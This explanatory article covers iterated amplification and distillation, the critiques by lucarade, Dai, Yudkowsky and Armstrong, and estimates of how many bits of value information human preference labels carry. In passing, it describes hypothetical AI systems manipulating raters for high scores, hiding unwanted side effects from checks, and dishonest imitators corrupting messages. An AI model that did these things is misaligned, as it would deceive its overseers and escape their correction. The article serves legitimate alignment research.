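# The information bottleneck in human feedback under iterated amplification and distillation

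## How do amplification and distillation work?

Iterated amplification and distillation is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor judge alone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, devised it, and the literature mostly calls it "iterated amplification" or IDA. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI system, a new system learns from those answers, and copies of the new system then help the person answer harder questions. If all goes well, the final system is far more capable than any person and still acts on the person's values. This depends on how much information about those values reaches the learner, and the "information bottleneck" objection is that too little does.

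### The missing training signal

A machine learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. For the game of Go, a program can supply it, because the rules settle who has won. For labelling a picture or driving a car well, a person can show how to do it or judge an attempt. Neither a program nor a person can supply the signal for tasks such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system, because nobody can take in enough of the task to say whether an AI system did it well. Waiting for results doesn't help much either, since evidence on the long-term health of a transit system takes about ten years to arrive.

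Developers can fall back on a proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system pursuing such a proxy hard enough may manipulate users into giving high ratings. Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), describes the difficulty as a trade-off. Training a system to copy people closely is fairly safe but keeps it near human ability. Rewarding good outcomes removes that limit, but the reward is again a proxy, and achieving the best possible score on an "almost" right proxy could be disastrous by the standards of the people who wrote it.

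Amplification is meant to escape the trade-off. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states two assumptions behind it. People must be able to break a piece of the task into clear smaller parts, and to do very small instances of the task unaided. For example, someone defending a computer network can ask separately about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. At the smallest scale, a person can say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

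### One round

In symbols, one round is

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

H is the human and A[n] is the AI system after n rounds. Amplify(H, A[n]) is the human working with several copies of that system. Distil means training a new, faster system on what they produce together. For example, the question might be which of two flats a family should rent.

1. H splits the question. What does each flat cost a month, with heating and travel? How long is everyone's journey to work or school? Is anything wrong with the building or the lease?
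2. Each subquestion goes to its own copy of A[n], which answers it separately.
3. H reads the answers. The first flat is 150 euros a month cheaper, the second saves the children twenty-five minutes a day, and both leases are sound. H picks the second flat.
4. The question and the final answer join a large set of such pairs, and A[n+1] learns to get from question to answer in one go.

In the next round, H can ask a single copy of A[n+1] the whole question about the flats, as one small part of answering a larger question, such as whether the family should move to another city.

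At the start A[0] is untrained and its answers are useless, so H ignores them and answers alone. A[1] therefore learns whatever simple answers H can give without help, A[2] learns answers that H assembled from simple ones, and so on. Cotra compares this with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program whose neural network suggests moves. A search procedure runs the network many times to find a better move than the network would pick alone, and the network then learns to predict the result of the search. Go has a score that exists outside the loop, but there is no such score for the flats. Christiano and colleagues state explicitly that the standard of a good answer lies only in how the human coordinates the copies and combines what they return.

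*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an overview that includes comments by Christiano, explains that amplification raises ability by some amount a and distillation lowers it by some amount d, so a round is worth running only if a is larger than d. Christiano adds there that the repetition would happen alongside ordinary training and take no extra time. The process would therefore run continuously, and dividing it into numbered rounds is a way to make it easier to think about.

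If every distillation were perfect, A[1] would answer as H does alone, A[2] as H does with copies of A[1] to consult, and A[3] as H does with copies of A[2]. A commenter under Cotra's summary calculated that if H consults two copies each time, the system after n rounds imitates 2ⁿ − 1 humans, or 1,023 after ten rounds. Christiano calls the endless version HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It consists of a human who can consult copies of the same arrangement, each with its own copies to consult. No real system would reach this limit because, as Hubinger (2020) points out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, doing so would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. HCH is still useful as a target because one can ask whether a very large tree of humans would give trustworthy answers.

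### Where the human comes in

H contributes to the round by choosing the subquestions, answering small questions directly, and combining the subanswers. The designers also contribute by deciding which questions the system trains on. Values can affect any of these choices. For example, a person who never thinks to ask about the children's journey has already partly decided between the flats. But values matter most when H combines the subanswers, because no fact about either flat settles whether twenty-five minutes of the children's day are worth 150 euros a month. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about their transit example, where somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to compare one group's benefit with another's. They hope the learner will acquire these value judgements along with the skill.

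In Christiano and colleagues' implementation, the learner, A[n+1], trains only on pairs of questions and answers, so its data leave out the subquestions and how H weighed them. It may therefore reach the same answers by a different route. To save H's time, they also train a second model to predict H's decisions, and this predictor, rather than H, generates the learner's training data. They expect that a sophisticated system could eventually help choose the subquestions and combine the answers.

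### Imitation and approval

Distillation can work by imitation or by approval. In imitation, the learner copies the amplified human's answers. In approval, the learner produces its own answer, the amplified human rates it, and training rewards the learner for high ratings. Under imitation, A[n+1] would see "take the second flat", while under approval it would propose a flat, perhaps with reasons, and receive a rating.

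Hubinger shows that imitation and approval have different limits. Perfect imitation leads to HCH, a tree made up entirely of humans. Approval in general leads to a tree in which humans alternate with models trained for the approval of the level below them, and any of those models might learn to get high ratings with convincing but bad answers. The two limits coincide if H settles on an answer before seeing the learner's and then rates the learner by how close it came. An advantage of approval is that people can often recognise a good idea they would not have had, so a learner trained on approval can go beyond anything H would have written. In his comments in *My Understanding*, Christiano prefers approval for distillation and stresses that the human and the AI copies produce the rating together, because an unaided human would not understand what the system was doing.

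### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small problems from computer science, with distillation by imitation. The learner had to:

- say where an item ends up after a given shuffle of 64 items has been repeated many times;
- find the value of a variable in a chain of 64 assignments;
- add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern;
- find the distance between two points in a network;
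- find the label that belongs to the cluster containing a given point.

A short hand-written program took the place of the human, H, and split each question by a fixed rule. For example, it split the question of where an item lands after 2k shuffles into two: where the item lands after k shuffles, and where an item in that position lands after k more. The answers to the simplest questions, such as where one shuffle sends an item, came directly from the data and were always correct.

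The learner was never trained on correct answers to the full problems, but it learned to solve them almost as fast as an identical model that was. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question. It also needed far less supervision, with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program for each task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. On the shuffling task, for which the paper tracks accuracy level by level, the learner was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it was copying.

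This was good evidence that the loop can run stably without any outside score. It could not be evidence about values, because every question had one right answer and the stand-in for H applied the same short rule each time. At most 24,000 examples were enough to learn that rule. A person who weighs money against children's time has no such rule for a model to learn. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, and OpenAI wrote in its announcement that a real human would have introduced "complications" that it left for later.

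### Attempts since then

Later work has mostly studied amplification. Ought, a non-profit that studied whether people can solve problems in separate pieces, ran trials in which each participant judged a single step of an argument about a film review without seeing the review or the other steps. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) reports that participants caught some invalid arguments but often disagreed about which steps were sound, even in arguments of five steps or fewer. Wei Dai, a regular critic of Christiano's scheme, commented under the post that the results did not seem very conclusive. EleutherAI, a research group, had the language model GPT-3 solve, piece by piece, arithmetic problems that it could not solve whole.

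Two studies from 2026 partly reversed the roles of people and current models. The model split the question, and people answered the pieces on which the model was unsure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, count a 2021 project that summarised whole books piece by piece as an early success of the approach. In their own tests, the benefit depended heavily on the task. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and fell by almost 42 on graduate-level science questions, though both figures rest on small samples. Accuracy did not change on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The model had divided the conversations by subject matter, such as gardening advice, so no subtask covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. This failure matters because the method relies on the splitting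 and combining to set the standard for a good answer.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. Subtask delegation raised the accuracy of three-person panels from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on the questions that the comparison model, a version of Gemini, got wrong by itself, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, so they corrected fewer of the model's errors. One likely reason is that people had little left to do, since on one dataset the assistant had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. Shi and colleagues caution that they observed differences between conditions and did not establish what caused them. Neither study trained a new system on the resulting answers, so neither tested distillation or a second round.

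### Measuring what gets through

Information theory provides units for measuring how much of H's values reaches the learner. The basic unit is the *bit*, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one flat among eight equally likely ones takes three such questions, so it requires three bits. Predictable answers carry less information. If an overseer approves nine answers in ten, each verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average.

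*Mutual information* is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose that a parent cares most about either time or money, and the learner considers the two equally likely, so it has one bit of uncertainty. The parent chooses a flat that fits this value three times in four, and otherwise chooses based on something else, such as a nice kitchen or a bad mood. After seeing the choice, the learner still has about 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the choice revealed about 0.19 bits about the value.

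*Channel capacity* is the most mutual information that one use of a channel can carry, however the inputs are chosen. If people choosing between two buttons, "good" and "bad", press the wrong one 10% of the time, the capacity is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits per press. Better questions cannot raise this limit, so getting more information through requires more presses or a better set of buttons.

The *data processing inequality* is a theorem: processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Write V for what a person values, J for what the person judges in a given case, and Y for the signal that the learner observes. If V affects Y only by way of J, then

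I(V; Y) ≤ I(V; J),

where I stands for mutual information. Say the parent chooses the second flat and the letting agent writes down "second flat". The agent's assistant can translate the note or turn it into a ten-page report, and the report will still hold nothing more about why the parent chose as they did. The assistant may happen to know that most parents dislike long school journeys, and may guess well on that basis, but then the knowledge came from other parents and not from the note.

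An information bottleneck here is a stage of the process that passes on less information about human values than later systems need. The term has a different meaning in InfoRM, a method for training reward models, whose "information bottleneck" objective is designed to remove irrelevant detail from a model's internal representation.

Distillation by imitation can convey far more bits per example than distillation by approval. An answer that H picks from a thousand equally likely ones carries about ten bits, while a verdict of "good" or "bad" carries at most one. But most of those ten bits may concern heating bills or turns of phrase, so the total is a poor guide to how many concern values. Hubinger expects approval to give the richer training signal because he thinks judging is easier than producing, though he allows that it may turn out otherwise. His view is compatible with the bit counts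 because a single verdict, though it holds few bits, bears directly on what the learner just did, including things that H would never have thought to demonstrate.

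## Why might human behaviour be too coarse to carry values?

Christiano (2018), in *Prize for probable problems*, offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was "doomed". Half the money went to Wei Dai for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). Corrigibility is a system's disposition to help its operators, including by letting them correct it, and Dai described a dilemma in learning it from people. Showing a person a lot of material at once may corrupt them, and the system then learns from a corrupted teacher. Small pieces are safer, but they don't contain all the information the system needs.

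"Issues with Iterated Distillation and Amplification", an essay by a writer who posts as lucarade, states the information argument most directly, but it came too late for the prize. It probably dates from late April 2018, because lucarade posted a copy under Christiano's announcement and regretted having only just learned of the contest.

### What lucarade grants

The essay begins by conceding almost everything that a critic might dispute. lucarade assumes that:

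- nothing the overseers read can manipulate them, they always behave corrigibly themselves, and they give the work as much time as experts realistically could;
- a vote among several copies removes any error that a sound copy could recognise;
- the copies never conspire;
- an overseer can understand why a weaker system acts as it does;
- training removes the risk that a system behaves well in tests and catastrophically in use.

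lucarade also asks only for corrigibility, not for a system that already knows what people value. The claim is that even this modest goal fails, for five reasons. Overseers cannot produce enough training data, since a reasonable amount would take many experts years of full-time work. Errors that nobody can see spread from copy to copy. The learner does not see the information behind the human's decisions. It picks up the behaviour of corrigibility without the concept. Finally, the world changes, so behaviour that was safe last year may be catastrophic now.

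The argument depends on all five points together, and lucarade leaves open whether fewer would be enough. A good answer to any one of them defeats the argument as it stands, though a shorter version might survive. The shortage of data looks like the easiest point to answer, because a model that predicts H's decisions can turn a few thousand of them into a much larger training set, as in the 2018 experiment. But by the data processing inequality, the larger set contains no more information about H than the original decisions.

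### Decisions without their reasons

Information loss, as lucarade calls it, begins because H makes decisions using everything H knew before training, while A[n+1] sees only what H and the copies of A[n] did. A[n+1] has to explain H's decisions using the information it can see, so it attributes them to the wrong causes.

Suppose H picks the more expensive flat because H once lived on the cheaper flat's street and remembers the lorries at night. Nobody mentioned street noise in the question, and no copy of A[n] reported on it. The learner sees only that H pays 150 euros a month more for a flat that saves the children twenty-five minutes a day. That is 500 minutes over twenty school days, so the learner concludes that H values an hour of the children's time at 18 euros or more. The true figure may be 5 euros. When another family has to choose between flats on two quiet streets, the learner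 will recommend one that H would consider a waste of money.

More examples only sometimes fix this. If noise is unrelated to journey times, H's memories push some choices one way and some the other, and the learner's estimate comes out about right over many choices. But if flats far from the school tend to be on noisy roads, the learner repeats the mistake with every new example, because it attributes what H paid for quiet to the short journey. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

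According to lucarade, Christiano regards missing context as a problem for all learning rather than a reason why amplification in particular would fail. In comments under *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano asks whether the same difficulty would arise with a "secure human" in the AI's place. If it would, he considers it outside the problem he is trying to solve. This test would exclude the error about the flats, because a trustworthy human assistant who had never heard about the lorries would make it too.

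lucarade replies that people do learn how someone else decides without access to that person's memories. They ask, and they choose the next question in the light of the last answer. On this view, the fault lies with training methods that lack any "direct and adaptive extraction of information" from the human. An assistant who asked why H had turned down the cheaper flat would know about the lorries in ten seconds.

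This is a good rejoinder, but it narrows the claim. If one question can repair the loss, human behaviour is too coarse only for a learner that observes without asking questions. Christiano's scheme allows questions. He expects a system trained his way to seek information to the extent that its overseers reward it for doing so, and he admits that it may ask too little if they fail to see the value of its questions.

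### Behaviour without the concept

Because of the missing information, lucarade argues, the learner can find out how a corrigible system behaves but not what corrigibility is. For example, a system that stops whenever H types "stop" during training may have learned to let the people responsible for it correct it, or it may have learned to obey messages from H's account. Both would produce the same record of behaviour until someone stole H's password and used the account to give the system orders.

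lucarade allows that the learned behaviour may be an extremely good approximation, and that it would probably do no harm if hidden errors did not build up over the rounds. A changing world adds to the danger. Every system has to rely on rules of thumb about which actions lead to which results, and these rules go out of date. A system that understands why it should accept correction can work out what that requires in new conditions, whereas a system with only the behaviour will go on doing what used to be safe. Retraining would help, and since Christiano expects the rounds to run continuously, an overseer could correct an outdated habit. But the overseer would have to notice it in time.

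The argument assumes a learner with no prior concept of corrigibility, which was reasonable for a scheme whose first system, A[0], is untrained. Developers now usually start from language models trained on vast amounts of human writing, much of it about advice, obedience and correction. Feedback may only need to select a concept that such a model already has, which takes less information than teaching a new one, though it could still select the wrong concept.

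Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a different reason to doubt that examples of corrigible behaviour would teach a system the concept. He thinks corrigibility probably has a core much simpler than human values as a whole, but he expects training on labelled examples to miss it because deferring to someone else conflicts with how a capable mind would otherwise reason. He compares this to a superintelligence that believes 51 is a prime number (it is 3 × 17), acts on that belief even at a loss, never learns to work around it, and is otherwise sane. He thinks such a mind could exist, but he doesn't think anyone would get it by training a system on people's guesses about what it would do.

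### How exact must the imitation be?

Yudkowsky wrote his main challenge to Christiano's scheme in March 2018, and MIRI (2018) published it on 19 May with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky first explains why he finds imitation promising. A system that imitated a person exactly would have that person's good and bad qualities, and nobody would have to state the person's values or work out which parts of the behaviour expressed them. Real imitation is inexact, though, and he asks how fast this guarantee weakens as the copy gets worse.

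He worries because of what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can easily check this by running the program and counting its moves. But if the program also drives the computer's memory chips so that they send out mobile-phone signals, it still passes every test of cube-solving. The developer can reward X, solving the cube, but wants X and only X, and no simple test covers every unwanted extra, or Y, that a program might contain. Exact imitation would avoid the problem, since the copy's work would contain a hidden transmitter only if the person's did.

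Yudkowsky thinks the protection from inexact imitation depends on how the copy differs from the original. If we know only that its output is numerically close to the person's, he expects the protection to vanish quickly, because a clever adversary can do a lot of harm with small changes. If we know for certain that the copy is Paul Christiano with five fewer IQ points, the protection is good, because a slightly less intelligent Christiano still would not hide a transmitter in a cube-solver. If we know only that no human can tell the copy from a person, there is no protection against any Y that humans cannot detect. Distillation by imitation tests for numerical closeness, and distillation by approval depends on what the overseer notices, so neither can certify that the copy is only slightly less intelligent.

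A developer also cannot make imitation safe by using a weak imitator. Yudkowsky argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outdoing them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. A faithful imitator of people would therefore have to be more capable than they are, and someone would have to trust it before it had learned anything about being trustworthy.

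Yudkowsky also estimates how much human behaviour it would take to expose a dishonest imitator. He imagines an amplified group that exchanges a quadrillion messages, of which an attacker needs to corrupt only a billion. The imitator then has to move just one millionth of its probability from honest messages to corrupt ones, so each genuine human sample lowers its odds by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁶. After N samples the odds have fallen by a factor of about

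e^(−N/1,000,000).

A million samples make the honest imitator only 2.7 times as likely as the dishonest one, and it takes seven million to make it more than a thousand times as likely. Yudkowsky estimates that sorting through a million candidates would take 14 million samples. Each sample is one person thinking for a day, so that is about 38,000 years of human thought. One day's thought provides about 1.4 millionths of a bit of information about which imitator is honest.

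Christiano doubted the estimate. His best guess was that a small, fixed number of samples for each bad imitator would be enough under plausible assumptions, and Yudkowsky conceded that he might be missing a mathematical trick. The calculation also applies to only one way of getting a reliable system, which is to train very many imitators and remove the bad ones. Christiano had listed this method as a possibility in an earlier discussion but had since become pessimistic about it for other reasons.

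Christiano agrees that perfect imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but he does not think it plausible and does not rely on it. He relies instead on informed oversight and training for the worst case. In informed oversight, a more capable overseer gets enough insight into a weaker system's reasoning to tell when an action serves some hidden purpose. Training for the worst case means searching for situations in which the system would behave badly, or showing that there are none. Christiano says an imperfect copy may then "mess up all over the place", as long as it is not working towards something harmful. He calls both problems hard and says that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his scheme was doomed.

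The disagreement therefore shifts from the imitation to the checks on it. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky predicted that a system trained for X would mostly conform to X but have "squiggles", where unusual inputs make it depart from what its trainers intended. He thought that realistic increases in computing power would not remove them. Christiano replied that some engineering problems, once solved, stay solved as systems grow. He put the chance that alignment is one of them at more than one in three and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% sure that it is not, but neither had an experiment to settle the question.

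### What would it mean to preserve alignment?

Values can also get lost during amplification, before the learner has seen anything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. If the room orders dinner, the person inside cannot express a taste in food. Similarly, if thousands of decent people each handle one small piece of a design that none of them understands, their decency does not influence what the design is for. Christiano replies that he has never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. He thinks misalignment comes from particular pressures in training, and he hopes to combine weak systems without introducing them. He grants that this depends on whether difficult thinking can be split up that way.

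Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, questions whether there is anything definite to preserve. As Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, points out, an AI system is normally aligned only for certain tasks and at a certain level of power. A spam filter acts in its users' interests as long as it cannot send or block messages on its own account. Write T[n] for the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] for the policies it can choose among. Armstrong accepts that some process could probably guarantee the following:

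If A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], then A[n+1] is aligned on T[n] using P[n].

But A[n+1] is built to do more than A[n]. People want a guarantee that it is aligned when it uses the powers P[n+1] on the tasks T[n+1], and good behaviour on the old tasks with the old powers does not provide that guarantee.

Small tasks make this harder, because whether an action is acceptable often depends on facts far outside the task. Armstrong asks whether an AI system driving someone to a meeting may run over a pigeon. The answer depends on whether the bird is a common pigeon in an overcrowded city or the last male passenger pigeon. A copy working on one piece of a task would need either the full context, which defeats the purpose of splitting the task, or a complete specification of every trade-off, which for anything complicated is as hard as the original problem of stating human values.

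He also doubts that H's values are definite enough to transmit. Someone may endorse friendship and love without having spelled out what they are, and may hold other values that contradict each other. When H has to decide, H fills the gaps and settles the contradictions with whatever comes to mind, or with whatever the copies' summaries have encouraged. The learner would then receive a clear signal about a preference that H did not have until the question came up, and a wider channel would not fix this.

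When a commenter denied that people have values, Christiano replied that his scheme does not explicitly depend on "human values" and so should be unusually robust to their absence. In later discussion with Armstrong, he defined alignment in a way meant to carry over from one round to the next. An aligned system takes no unaligned actions, and it judges its more capable successor's decisions in a way that keeps the successor aligned, including in how that successor judges the next one. Armstrong accepted that this property carries over, but found it much less intuitive than ordinary good behaviour. He suspected that any such definition would either be too narrow to make a system safe or already contain everything about human values, in which case the rounds would add nothing. He thought the method might be useful if people stopped early, at around the tenth system, and used the amplified human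 to work on how to identify human values.

### The argument in premises

Put together, these objections make one argument with five premises:

1. The signal that the learner observes leaves out part of what guided the human.
2. Several sets of values, or several rules of conduct, fit that signal equally well.
3. These alternatives lead to different actions in situations that training did not cover, and later systems will meet such situations.
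4. Nothing else in the process picks out the right alternative. The learner's prior, its questions to the human and the amplified overseer's checks all fail to do so.
5. Later rounds keep or enlarge the mistake instead of correcting it.

If all five hold, some later system will act against human values without its overseers having seen it coming.

lucarade needs every premise, and needs errors to grow from round to round as well as persist. Yudkowsky needs less. Even a learner with a complete record of H's thoughts could conceal an unwanted Y, so he does not have to assume that reasons are missing from the signal, and a single powerful and unfaithful imitator would do the damage without any further rounds. He does need the overseer's checks to fail. Armstrong has no real objection to distillation, so his case does not depend on what gets lost between H and the learner. He needs later systems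 to face new tasks with new powers, and he holds a stronger version of the second premise, in which several sets of values fit H as well as the signal. For Dai, the information is missing even earlier, because an overseer who sees only small pieces never had it.

Christiano had already listed some of these premises among the ways his scheme might fail when he announced the prize. He thought that corrigibility might be too hard to learn or might not survive amplification, and that amplification might magnify some kinds of error. He mainly disputes the fourth premise, because informed oversight and worst-case training are meant to catch what the signal leaves out. He also insists that his scheme does not work by watching people and inferring their values. If so, the signal has to convey corrigibility, which may take much less information than conveying those values.

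None of the five premises is stated in terms of bits. Critics often switch between three claims that need different answers, and only one of those claims is about how much information a judgement contains.

*Each judgement carries few bits.* If this is the only problem, more judgements or richer ones can solve it. The parent whose choices fit their main value three times in four reveals only about 0.19 bits per choice. But if the choices are independent, a learner that sees 25 of them and goes with the majority will be wrong only about once in 300 cases. Both lucarade's claim about a shortage of training data and Yudkowsky's about 14 million samples describe this problem.

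*Different values can produce the same choices, however many we observe.* One parent may want the children to have more free time, while another hates driving. As long as every school run is by car, both will always choose the flat with the shorter drive, and even a million such choices would not distinguish them. Telling them apart requires a different kind of evidence, such as whether they would choose a flat near a slow school bus, what they say when asked for their reasons, or prior knowledge of what parents usually care about.

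*Losses grow over rounds.* This claim is about how error changes as each system trains the next. A learner might misread H badly in the first distillation and then pass on the same misreading for a hundred rounds, in which case the loss would not grow. But a learner that is almost perfect in each round could still end up far from H if its small errors all point the same way and add up.

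## How much does a human judgement tell a learner?

A person who compares two answers and picks the better one gives the learner at most one bit. The learner usually gets much less, because the same person may pick differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want AI systems to use what they remember about a user, measured this inconsistency. Participants compared two replies to a query on a five-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them judged again three days later, and they preferred the same reply both times in 68% of the 75 repeated comparisons.

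### From agreement to bits

Suppose that a person picks the reply that fits their values with probability p, and that mistakes on different days are independent. Two judgements agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

An agreement rate of 68% gives p = 0.8, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A label that is right 80% of the time leaves about 0.72 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the right answer, so it carries about 0.28 bits. A million such labels carry at most about 35 kilobytes.

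The rate depends a lot on the question. When participants had at first found one reply only slightly better, they chose the same side again in 17 of 29 cases, against 34 of the other 46. Different people can agree even less. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where annotators judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, pairs of annotators agreed 56% of the time, and tossing coins would have given 50%. The same arithmetic gives these figures:

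| Who judged, and what | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Bits per label | A million labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, persuasiveness | 56% | 67% | 0.09 | 11 kB |
| One person twice, slight preferences | 59% | 71% | 0.13 | 16 kB |
| One person twice, all comparisons | 68% | 80% | 0.28 | 35 kB |
| One person twice, all but slight preferences | 74% | 85% | 0.38 | 47 kB |

These estimates are all rough. With only 75 comparisons, sampling error alone means the true rate of self-agreement could be anywhere from 57% to 79%, which corresponds to 0.11 to 0.46 bits. The first row also measures something different from the others, because two people may disagree about an argument when different things persuade them, without either making a mistake. For a scheme that learns from one human, H, a single person's consistency is the better guide.

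The calculation also treats every comparison as equally hard. If instead 36 in every 100 are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and people answer the other 64 at random, agreement is again 36 + 32 = 68%. But a learner that could identify the easy comparisons would get a full bit from each of them and nothing from the rest, an average of 0.36 bits. As long as mistakes are independent, an agreement rate of 68% therefore means between 0.28 and 0.36 bits per label.

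The agreement rate can be badly misleading if mistakes are not independent. Annotators who always pick the longer reply agree every time, so the formula gives a full bit per label, even if length has nothing to do with what anyone values. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, had both people and language models judge 300 pairs of replies. The models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among the people, and agreed with the people about 80% of the time or more. *TaP* presents this as evidence that the models' labels are reliable. They may be, but models with similar training may also share biases, and agreement rates cannot distinguish shared biases from reliability.

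### How much a dataset holds

Actual datasets often have far fewer than a million labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons by human annotators. At one bit each, the comparisons total about 5 kilobytes, the size of two typed pages of plain text. At 0.28 bits each, they total 1.4 kilobytes.

The true figure for this dataset is probably higher. Its labels record how strongly the annotator preferred one reply, so each can hold more than one bit. Its annotators also look unusually consistent, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890, where 1 means perfect agreement. This score cannot be used in the formula above because it corrects for chance agreement and counts small differences in strength as partial agreement. Even at three bits per label, all the labels together would hold only about 15 kilobytes.

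Not all of these bits give the learner new information about values. If a hundred comparisons have already shown that H prefers polite replies to rude ones, another adds almost nothing. Mistakes on individual items also tend to stay in the data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in one preference dataset it reuses, most comparisons have a single annotator, so nobody can find mistakes in them by checking one annotator's answer against another's. The learner has to average over similar comparisons instead.

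A written demonstration holds far more information than a comparison. If H writes 200 words recommending one of two flats, and each word is as hard to predict as a pick from eight equally likely ones, the text holds 600 bits, as much as about 2,000 comparisons at 0.28 bits each. But perhaps only two or three of those bits depend on what H values, such as those that show which flat H recommends and whether the children's journey comes before the rent.

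### An error floor

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) tries to turn such limits into a limit on how well any learner can do. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, with proofs but no experiments. Cao treats the person giving feedback as two channels in a row, from V to J and from J to Y, each with its own capacity. Y can then hold no more information about V than the smaller of the two capacities.

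Information can be lost either in forming a judgement or in expressing it. A parent who thinks for a week about which flat to rent, but can answer only by pressing one of two buttons, loses most of the information in expressing the judgement. A parent who glances at two listings for ten seconds and then writes a page about them loses most of it in judging. Cao expects judging to be the usual bottleneck, based on research in economics and cognitive science on how people simplify problems so that they can think about them at all. If so, giving people more time to judge would help more than giving them more response options.

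To get from capacity to error, suppose that there are M equally likely value systems, each of which calls for a different action. The learner sees Y, chooses an action, and scores 0 if the action is right and 1 if it is wrong. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

error ≥ 1 − (I(V; Y) + 1) / log₂ M.

log₂ M is the number of bits needed to single out one value system. The extra 1 allows for the learner's uncertainty about whether it has guessed right, which is at most one bit.

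If there are 2²⁰ possible value systems, or about a million, log₂ M is 20, though human values may really need more or fewer bits. A single one-bit judgement then leaves an error floor of 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. Ten independent one-bit judgements about the same values leave a floor of 1 − 11/20 = 0.45. To bring the error down to 10%, the learner needs at least 17 bits. At about 0.28 bits per comparison, that takes at least 62 comparisons, even if they are perfectly chosen.

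Fano's inequality guarantees a minimum error rate, but the actual rate can be much higher. One answer to a yes-or-no question can at best halve a million candidates, so a learner that then has to name the right one will fail 99.9998% of the time, compared with the guaranteed minimum of 90%. Ten such answers leave about a thousand candidates and an error rate of 99.9%. Fano's inequality gives lower numbers because it also covers signals that usually reveal nothing and occasionally reveal everything. For example, a signal that reveals all 20 bits one time in twenty also averages one bit, and a learner that receives it fails about 95% of the time.

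In Cao's general formula, the floor is also proportional to the smallest loss that a wrong guess can cause. When the learner has to choose among a million unrelated actions and only one will do, that loss is 1. But suppose it has to rank ten flats in the order H would put them, and the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. There are about 3.6 million rankings and 45 pairs, and the closest wrong ranking gets only one pair wrong, so the smallest loss is 1/45. One bit of feedback then gives a floor of about 2%. A set of rankings further apart from one another might give a higher floor, and Cao defines the "information wall" as the highest floor that any suitable set produces. Still, the example shows that a learner can know very little about exact values and do little harm, provided that similar values call for similar actions. The earlier worries about catastrophe depend on similar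 values sometimes calling for different actions.

### Do more labels help?

Cao concludes that "more samples alone cannot lower the risk", because the formula does not contain the number of labels. If this were true of human feedback in general, collecting more comparisons could never make up for a weak channel. Whether it is true depends on what the labels are about.

In Cao's model, each label comes with its own freshly drawn values, and the learner sees only one signal about the values it has to serve. The learner is like a letting agent who has served a million families and gets one yes-or-no answer from a new family. If the new family's values are drawn at random from a million equally likely possibilities, the earlier families' answers can teach the agent what a "yes" usually means, but not which values this family has. The agent still has only one bit about them. This conclusion would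 be weaker for real families, since most parents want similar things and past clients are some guide to new ones.

The conclusion fails when many labels concern the same values and their errors are independent. The limit then depends on what all the labels reveal together, I(V; Y₁, …, Yₙ), which can grow with every label. This is why, in the example above, ten one-bit judgements halve the floor and nineteen remove it. Noisy labels also work, but more slowly, as with the parent whose main value showed in the majority of 25 choices. H's values should stay much the same from one case to the next, so Cao's theorem doesn't prevent a learner from working them out over many rounds of questions.

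More labels also fail to help if they all pass through the same faulty stage of judgement. Suppose that H judges flats only from listings, and that the listings never mention street noise. H's choices then contain no information about how much H would pay for quiet, and neither do the choices of a thousand other people who read the same listings. If a single judgement J lies behind all the signals, the data processing inequality gives

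I(V; Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≤ I(V; J),

however large n is. If J holds ten bits about V, the floor in the example stays at 0.45 for ever.

In practice, feedback contains both independent and shared errors. Suppose annotators share a habit that leads them all to the wrong answer in a tenth of cases, and they make independent mistakes in the rest. More labels will bring the error down towards 10% but no further. Agreement rates cannot be used to find this limit, so an experimenter would have to compare the labels with better judgements of the same cases, for example by people who had visited the flats.

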